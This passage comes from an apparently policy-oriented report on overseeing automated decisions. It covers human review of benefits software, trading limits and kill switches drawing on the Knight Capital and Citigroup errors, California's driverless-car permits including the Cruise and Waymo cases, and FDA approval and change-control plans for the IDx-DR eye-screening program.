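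### What a reviewer adds besides accuracy

Some reasons for human review have nothing to do with error rates. Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and he grants that doing justice to an individual takes human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context. Someone who loses her home or her income may reasonably want an official to have considered her case and to answer for the result, and she does not get that from an official who signs whatever the program produces.

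Review also lets people contest a decision with evidence the software never had. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, describes a Polish system that checks whether patients have health insurance. A patient who disagrees with the result signs a statement and has two weeks to supply proof, usually pay slips. The procedure works well in most cases, but it can fail migrants without a national identity number and homeless people without documents. In the formula, the claimant's evidence raises the catch rate. If wrongly treated people complain more often than others, a larger share of the reviewed files also contains errors. But many victims never complain, as happened with the Child Benefit suspensions, and Green objects that those who do have already suffered the harm.

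Another reason to keep a person involved is that a model learns from past cases and may go badly wrong on one unlike any of them. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) recommends more human control where relevant facts are unstructured or unknown in advance, where it is unclear which law applies, or where officials must balance competing rights. It mentions a European public body that gave up an AI pilot on housing benefits because legislation changed too often for the software to estimate income. A reviewer who knows about a recent amendment can catch errors that the model cannot avoid.

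### Giving reviewers a chance, and testing them

Reviewers need time. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 files takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten full-time officers. If the agency sent them only the 10,000 doubtful files, the same ten officers could spend 100 minutes on each.

Reviewers also need evidence from outside the software, as Robodebt showed, and the order in which they see information matters. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. For example, an officer might establish where a claimant lives while software calculates the payment.

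Explanations of the output help less reliably. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the software, and office rules can undermine it. Allegheny County required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, which may prevent careless ones but also makes it easier to agree with the software. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious bias.

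Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that organisations should assess their reviewers continuously. The Parliament Magazine published a similar argument for mandatory tests of human oversight while the AI Act was still a proposal. An agency can test its officers by planting errors in their workload. It should use closed or invented files so that the planted errors don't harm claimants, and independent experts should decide the correct answers beforehand. The test must also include correct decisions, because an officer who rejected every automated decision would catch every planted error.

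A small test may not show whether full review reduces errors. If officers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 21% and 39%, a range that includes the 38% they need to break even in the first example. If they catch 120 of 400, the range narrows to roughly 25% to 35%, and the agency can conclude that full review adds more errors than it removes. The agency also learns that its officers will miss about 70% of wrong decisions however it words their instructions, which makes it hard to blame a single officer for missing one.

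The agency should repeat the test whenever it updates the software, even if the new version is better. If an update halved the error rate to 2.5%, officers who wrongly overturned 2% of correct decisions would have to catch 78% of the remaining errors to correct as many decisions as they got wrong.

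## Algorithmic trading: limits, logs and the power to stop

A benefits officer may need ten minutes or more to review one file, but trading software places orders too fast for anyone to review each one. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital made more than four million share trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Financial regulators therefore license trading firms and require them to keep their software within set limits and to be able to stop it.

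### Knight Capital's eighth server

*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), an enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg would never stop sending child orders.

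In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker on an order that had once activated the old code. Knight copied the new code onto the router over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

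On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors were affected too, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

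Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg there as well. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

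Knight was already subject to the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that are erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Its compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it did not identify which controls were missing. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error that he did not notice.

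Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. A trading firm has a strong reason of its own to prevent such errors, whereas families bore most of the cost of HMRC's wrongful benefit suspensions.

### One faulty order under EU rules

In the European Union, trading firms generally need an authorisation under MiFID II, the main directive on financial markets. The authorisation covers the firm, and no authority has to approve each program. Article 17 adds duties for firms that trade by algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the Union, sets out these duties in detail.

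A firm still has these duties if a trader approves the orders. The EU markets authority's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) treats trading as algorithmic if a program sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, even when a person must authorise the order. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision.

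Suppose a firm's program has to buy 10,000 shares at €20 each. It splits the purchase into child orders of 100 shares and sends ten a second, so it should finish in ten seconds. After an update, it no longer counts the shares it has bought and keeps sending orders after the ten seconds are up.

The firm should find the fault before the program trades. It must test a substantial update separately from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also record who made the change, who approved it and when. A test would expose this fault if it simulated completed purchases and ran for more than ten seconds.

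If the test misses the fault, the program's orders still have to pass automatic limits on their way to the exchange. Limits on order value and volume will not help, because each child order is only €2,000. A price limit will take effect only if the buying pushes the price up far enough. The regulation also requires an execution throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repetitions until a designated member of staff switches it back on. A throttle set at 150 child orders would let the firm buy 5,000 shares too many. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, which would block the first excess order. The SEC criticised Knight in 2013 for lacking a similar check.

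If these limits fail as well, the firm depends on its staff. The trader and an independent risk team must both monitor trading, and the system must alert them within five seconds of a relevant event. If they take another minute to react, the firm will have bought 65,000 unwanted shares for about €1.3 million.

The staff can then use the kill function, which must let them immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. But it cannot undo completed purchases, and the program will send new orders unless someone also shuts it down. The firm must also compare its own trading log with the exchange's records, in real time if the exchange supplies them that way, so it would see the error in records the faulty program did not produce. Exchanges can also halt trading when prices move sharply.

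High-frequency traders must keep records of their orders in a standard format, from which a supervisor can reconstruct what happened. Every firm that trades by algorithm must assess its systems and controls once a year and test whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The risk team writes the report, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it. This assessment is more demanding than Knight's review, but the firm still looks for gaps in its own controls.

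### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

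The trader checked only one of the fields that should have shown the basket's value. The data feed that supplied that field's price was not working, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most reported soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. The soft warning about the basket's total value did not give the amount, again because data were missing. The trader dismissed the soft warnings without reading them all. A final box showed that about $196 billion of shares would still be sold, and the trader clicked "OK".

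| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The FCA's values are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. A major European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. At 09:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position in a risk report, and cancelled the basket three and a half minutes later, after several attempts. The error cost Citigroup $48 million. Citigroup would probably have sold much more if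 the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such block. Its $2 billion limit on each stock was far too high. The orders that got past the hard blocks averaged about $670 million, whereas those in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved beyond a set threshold. Citigroup had loosened that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

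Within six seconds of the start of trading, the system generated 284 alerts about oversized orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave. The desk covering for that team did not escalate the alerts. It was telephoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's monitoring software filtered out most of the alerts meant for that team, which emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

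The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, reports that the regulator had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In 2020 the bank's internal auditors found that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft blocks. A year before the basket error, staff switched off a duplicated check, and a software bug disabled other controls along with it. The system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled control was supposed to generate it.

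Citigroup's regulator had a licence it could enforce, good information and four years to act, but did not get the missing block installed in time. Threatening to withdraw the licence would have been difficult, since the PRA considered the broker large enough to disrupt the British financial system if it failed. Citigroup added a limit on the total value of a basket within 11 days of the error.

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Unlike Knight's penalty, the two fines together were larger than the loss from the error.

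### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate limits that applied to orders before they reached the market. Their testing was less consistent, and some did not seem to consider a wide range of market conditions. Some self-assessments left out parts of the regulation, and at some firms the compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA disclosed that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

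ESMA's briefing followed a joint review that European supervisors conducted in 2024 because of the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built limits into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. Some of the guidance would have mattered at Citigroup. ESMA does not consider a limit to be a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and it recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss a soft block.

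Jakubowski reported in November 2026 that the FCA had again found failures at wholesale banks, which had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions (*FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

The EU's AI Act does not currently list trading as a high-risk use, so ESMA relies on existing trading rules to cover machine learning. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a model, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

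Limits on orders work without such explanations. A cap on the total value of a basket works just as well whether an excessive order comes from a typing error, forgotten code or a neural network. It does not catch a model that manipulates prices with orders of normal size. Firms need separate surveillance software to look for suspicious patterns, and the EU regulation allows the software's alerts to arrive on the next trading day.

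### What a benefits agency could copy

Several features of trading make these controls easier to apply. Orders contain a price and a quantity, which software can instantly compare with a limit. They pass through exchanges, which keep their own records and can halt trading. The firms that send them already need a licence. By contrast, a benefits agency's decisions usually don't pass through an outside body.

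An agency could still limit how many decisions its software makes before someone examines the results. Suppose HMRC had allowed no more than 1,000 suspensions until it knew how the first ones had turned out. At the error rate it later found, it would have wrongly suspended payments to about 600 families instead of some 14,400. But HMRC would first have had to start measuring wrongful suspensions.

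A limit is less useful when the error is something the operator intends to do. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a limit based on the rate at which staff had previously calculated debts would have been exceeded almost immediately, but the department wanted the faster rate and would have raised the limit.

Trading law deals with a similar problem when a client sends orders to an exchange through another firm's connection. The firm providing the connection must apply its own limits to the orders, and the client cannot change them. For benefits decisions, a finance ministry or an independent oversight body could control the limit, and the agency would have to show it the results of the first decisions before making more.

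Stopping is also harder to define outside trading. A firm can usually cancel an unexecuted order without harm, but if an agency switches off its payment software, families may get no money. The agency therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the software stops. For instance, it could continue existing payments and hold only new suspensions until an official reviews them.

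## Driverless car permits in California

A driverless car is harder to stop safely than a trading program because a car that halts in a busy lane can cause a crash. In November 2026, California concluded that the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, endangered road workers on freeways. The state barred the cars from all California freeways but let them continue on city streets. It could impose this partial ban because its permits specify where, when and how fast each company's cars may drive.

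### Four permissions

A company needs three permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the agency that licenses human drivers, and a fourth permission to charge passengers. The DMV has allowed cars with nobody at the wheel since 2018. It revised its rules on 28 April 2026, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the revision as the most significant update since 2018.

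The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for testing with a driver in the seat. The company must already have tested its cars under controlled conditions and must have $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Test drivers need a nearly clean driving record for the past three years. They must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was probably not doing this.

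Before testing without a driver, the company must cover 50,000 miles with test drivers across the car's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours it designed the system for. It must also notify local authorities, train the emergency services and keep a communication link between each car and remote staff.

Deployment means operating cars outside a testing programme. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to deploy cars that need no driver must complete another 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It must also certify that the cars obey traffic law and that it considers them safe. The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the testing satisfies the DMV that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The rules do not define "unreasonable", so the DMV has considerable discretion.

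Even then, the company may not charge for rides without permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026). Inside Global Tech (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules did not change the commission's requirements. The table shows the main conditions for ordinary cars.

| Permission | Main evidence | Regular reports | How the authority can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Safety case, insurance, trained test drivers | Crashes, system failures, hard braking | Suspension on 15 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
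| Driverless testing | Safety case, 50,000 miles with a test driver, remote support | Crashes, hard braking, cars stuck in traffic | Suspension on 15 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
| Deployment without a driver | Safety case, 50,000 driverless test miles | Crashes, miles driven, cars stuck in traffic | Suspension on 30 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information or an open recall of the driving system |
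| Paid rides | DMV deployment permit, passenger safety plan | Trip data | Suspension by the commission, or loss of the DMV permit |

The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, an equally safe car would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 95% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would still do so about 61% of the time. Test miles can expose crude faults, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case before approval and on reports afterwards.

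A company needs an amended permit, and normally 25,000 more test miles, before it adds a type of road or a new area, or lets its cars drive more than 15 miles per hour faster. For example, Waymo needed the DMV's approval in November 2025 to extend its area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area and most of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports. Software updates are not on the list of changes that require an amendment, although a single update can change how every car in the fleet drives.

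### Help from a distance

The 2026 rules distinguish two kinds of remote staff. Remote drivers steer or brake the car in real time. They need a DMV permit and much the same record as a test driver. Remote assistants only give the car information, advice or a new goal when it cannot handle a situation. They need a driving licence and training from the company. The California State Assembly confirmed with the DMV that a foreign licence is enough, so companies can employ assistants abroad.

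Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise a car, much as a trader can use a kill function. The company must explain to the DMV how it chooses the number of assistants on duty, but the rules set no minimum number per car.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. If each stop had needed three minutes of an assistant's attention, Waymo would have needed about 80 hours of work in one evening. A team large enough for ordinary days cannot do that much work when most of the fleet gets stuck at once.

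Since 1 July 2026, remote staff have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, won permission to run paid services round the clock in San Francisco in August 2023. Within days its cars had blocked emergency vehicles and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

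On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff tried to play the full video but probably had connection problems. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

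The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the complete video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, whereas General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its driverless permits cost Cruise far more than the penalties did. It never regained them, and General Motors announced in December 2024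 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, though it also blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition.

The DMV needed Cruise's own footage to judge whether Cruise should keep its permit. There was no driver to interview, and the car's cameras and sensors had the best record of what it did after the impact. A company in that position has a reason to answer narrowly, and the regulator may not know what else to ask.

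The present rules only partly solve this problem. The DMV can now demand video, sensor data and a description of any incident, and can suspend or restrict the permit of a company that does not respond. Every deployed car must also have a recorder, but it only has to keep the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so a recorder that met only the minimum might not have captured the dragging.

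### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the resulting recall in June covered 3,871 cars. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. The company updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

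On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

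On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found an "imminent hazard", mainly because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after incidents in May. The DMV did not announce the order until 17 November.

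The California DMV defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the department can finish investigating. The department can therefore act without waiting for an injury or finding the technical cause. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. That is weak evidence of safety, because even 15 incursions without an injury would be statistically compatible with an injury risk of up to 18% per incursion.

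The April rules made the freeway-only order possible by allowing the DMV to limit a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, or to require a test driver in the car. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force while the company waits. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or someone on its staff, so the company has to go to court for an independent decision.

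Waymo also suspended freeway rides outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its city service, which provides more than half a million trips a week, continued.

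In July Waymo itself announced that its improvements were good enough to resume freeway rides. This time the California DMV will decide. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department had set no timetable by 18 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two more recalls by the end of the month, one of them still without a fix. The DMV may immediately suspend cars with an open recall of their driving system.

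### Good averages and a repeated failure

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

That average can hide a serious danger in particular places. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, one of them in a closed work zone. If the driverless cars had 190, ten of them in closed work zones, they would be ten times as dangerous to road workers and still have 81% fewer injury crashes overall. The average is a strong reason to keep Waymo's cars on the road, but it is not enough to decide whether they should drive on freeways before Waymo fixes the fault.

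As with benefits software, one flaw can produce the same mistake many times. Three Waymo cars, for example, entered the same closure near Burlingame. Such mistakes can endanger road workers, who, unlike passengers, have not chosen to take the risk.

The restriction also adds some risk, because some passengers will switch to human drivers. If human-driven cars had one injury crash per million freeway miles and Waymo's cars had 82% fewer, moving 10 million miles of travel from Waymo to human drivers would cause about eight extra injury crashes. The restriction would then be justified only if it prevented at least that much harm in work zones. The real percentage for freeways could be very different, because Waymo had offered public freeway rides for less than eight months of the period it analysed.

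The DMV's definition of an imminent hazard does not require the agency to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. This is reasonable for a short emergency order, because the DMV would need to act before it could collect the figures. The longer the restriction lasts, the stronger the case for the DMV to ask Waymo for its freeway mileage, its near misses in work zones and a comparable rate for human drivers.

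### A technical supervisor in Germany and a responsible company in Britain

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since July 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. If the vehicle cannot continue within its limits, it must stop safely and alert the supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch a vehicle continuously and can supervise several.

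California gives remote staff similar powers, but in Germany the statute itself sets out the supervisor's role and duties. The role works well when a car detects a problem and requests assistance. It would have been less useful near Burlingame if the three cars had classified the closed road as open, because nothing would have triggered an alert. Like Knight Capital's staff, the German supervisor needs an alarm that does not depend on the faulty system detecting its own fault.

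Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an automated car drives. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator. If someone is in charge, they generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

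The Act also makes it a crime for a self-driving entity or licensed operator to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and senior managers can be liable. This addresses what went wrong at Cruise more directly than a supervisor would. A company could still make an honest mistake about which information matters, and prosecutors would have to prove what it knew. Most of the regime is not yet in operation, and in 2025 the government planned to complete it in the second half of 2027.

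### Slow permits, company data and cities without a veto

Companies and their supporters object that permits delay a technology that prevents injuries. The Public Utilities Commission received one Waymo request on 28 January 2026 and approved it on 14 August, after the company supplemented it in May. If Waymo's 82% figure holds in a new area, people there suffer avoidable injuries while a request is pending. The number of companies with permits to test with a driver has also fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, though business failures and mergers could explain that as easily as regulation.

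One reply is that Waymo has still grown quickly under the permits, to hundreds of thousands of weekly trips, and that the mileage requirements take only weeks to meet. Slow procedures also delay tighter controls. The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and finished them 20 months later, and until then it had no formal power to impose a partial restriction. The DMV could shorten the process for well-documented changes while still requiring approval in advance.

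Dependence on company data is a more serious weakness. If a deployed car drives through a construction closure without crashing or getting stuck, the company probably does not have to include the incident in any of the regular reports that California requires. The DMV would have to learn of it from the company, the police or the public. The agency can demand details in response to any credible report, including one on social media.

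Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The notice carries no fine. Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company and that what happens after the notice matters more. The DMV could use the notices to look for patterns across a fleet, and its count would be more reliable if police sent every notice directly to the department.

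Cities complain that they cannot refuse driverless cars, even though they bear the disruption. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's expansion across the city, citing emergency calls about cars that had blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. The commission allowed the expansion that August. The DMV's rules entitle cities to notice of where and when the cars will run, but do not require their consent. The Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, has sued to overturn the DMV's new rules for driverless trucks, arguing that the DMV did not properly study the consequences or give the public enough say (Teamsters 2026). The DMV did hold a workshop and a public hearing, and took comments on two later revisions.

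Defenders of statewide permits usually argue that a patchwork of local rules would make ordinary trips impossible. Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities, and a single ride can cross several of them. The emergency power to close an area also gives local officials some control, though only while the emergency lasts. Britain's Act gives local government more control over services that resemble taxis, because the national authority needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority before it can grant a passenger permit. A similar rule in California would have let San Francisco refuse Waymo's expansion in 2023, but the city would then have missed the later benefits of fewer crashes.

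## Medical software and proposals for a drug-style licence for algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and medical devices, controls some updates to software that makes medical decisions. California, by contrast, does not require a new permit when a company updates the software that drives its cars. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor reading them, whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Several legal scholars want to extend this kind of approval to algorithms outside medicine.

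### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can lead to blindness but often causes no symptoms until late, and many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations. With a program called IDx-DR, staff at a family doctor's practice can test for it. They photograph both eyes, and the program either refers the patient to a specialist for "more than mild" retinopathy or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

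According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, the maker tested the program at 10 primary care sites on 900 people with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. An outside reading centre graded a separate, more detailed set of images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared the program's results with those grades.

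The maker had set the passing thresholds beforehand. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly identifies as disease-free, had to exceed 82.5%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, with usable images for 96.1% of participants.

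If a practice tested 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, the program would at these rates catch 87 of them, miss 13, and refer 84 healthy people. About half of its referrals would be unnecessary. A specialist examines everyone who is referred, so a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary visit, whereas a missed case may go unnoticed for a year. The program was much less likely to miss urgent cases, catching 97.6% of the people who needed immediate evaluation.

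In earlier studies, eye specialists who looked into patients' eyes directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. These results suggest that the FDA was right not to demand perfection, though they do not prove that the program is better than a specialist, because it was tested on different patients.

Only about 200 of the trial's participants had the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 91%, and the lower end is below the pass mark. The trial measured whether the program agreed with expert graders, not whether fewer people went blind. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the program with specialists' examinations, and both sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers counted patients whose eyes staff could not photograph or whose images the program could not analyse.

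The FDA's permission is about as narrow as the trial. It covers use with one model of camera, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The program is not for pregnant women, whose retinopathy can progress quickly, or for people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss. It does not screen for other eye diseases.

### Approving changes in advance

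A device maker normally needs new clearance from the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker first judges whether a change meets that test and records its reasoning. For programs like IDx-DR, the FDA also requires a protocol that defines how large a technical change must be to count as significant. A new screen layout probably would not count, but retraining the program for a second camera might.

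If every improvement needs a new application, makers have a reason to keep selling an old version. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by giving the FDA express power to approve predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again.

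In its guidance, the FDA asks for three documents. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update, with the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. If an update fails its test, the maker must leave the old version in place. For a change the documents do not cover, the maker may need to apply in the usual way.

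How the plan defines a pass matters a great deal. Suppose a maker adapts an eye-screening program to a new camera, and the plan requires it to catch at least 85% of cases in a sample of 200 people with the disease. A version with a true sensitivity of 82% would have about a 16% chance of passing. If the maker tried ten such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about 80%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a wider margin. It should also compare each version with the original, since five updates that each lose one percentage point would lower a sensitivity of 87% to 82%.

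A government agency could use such a plan for its own software. HMRC's data-sharing board could have approved the Child Benefit match with a list of permitted changes. HMRC would then have had to go back to the board before moving the payroll check to the end of the process, unless the list included that change.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

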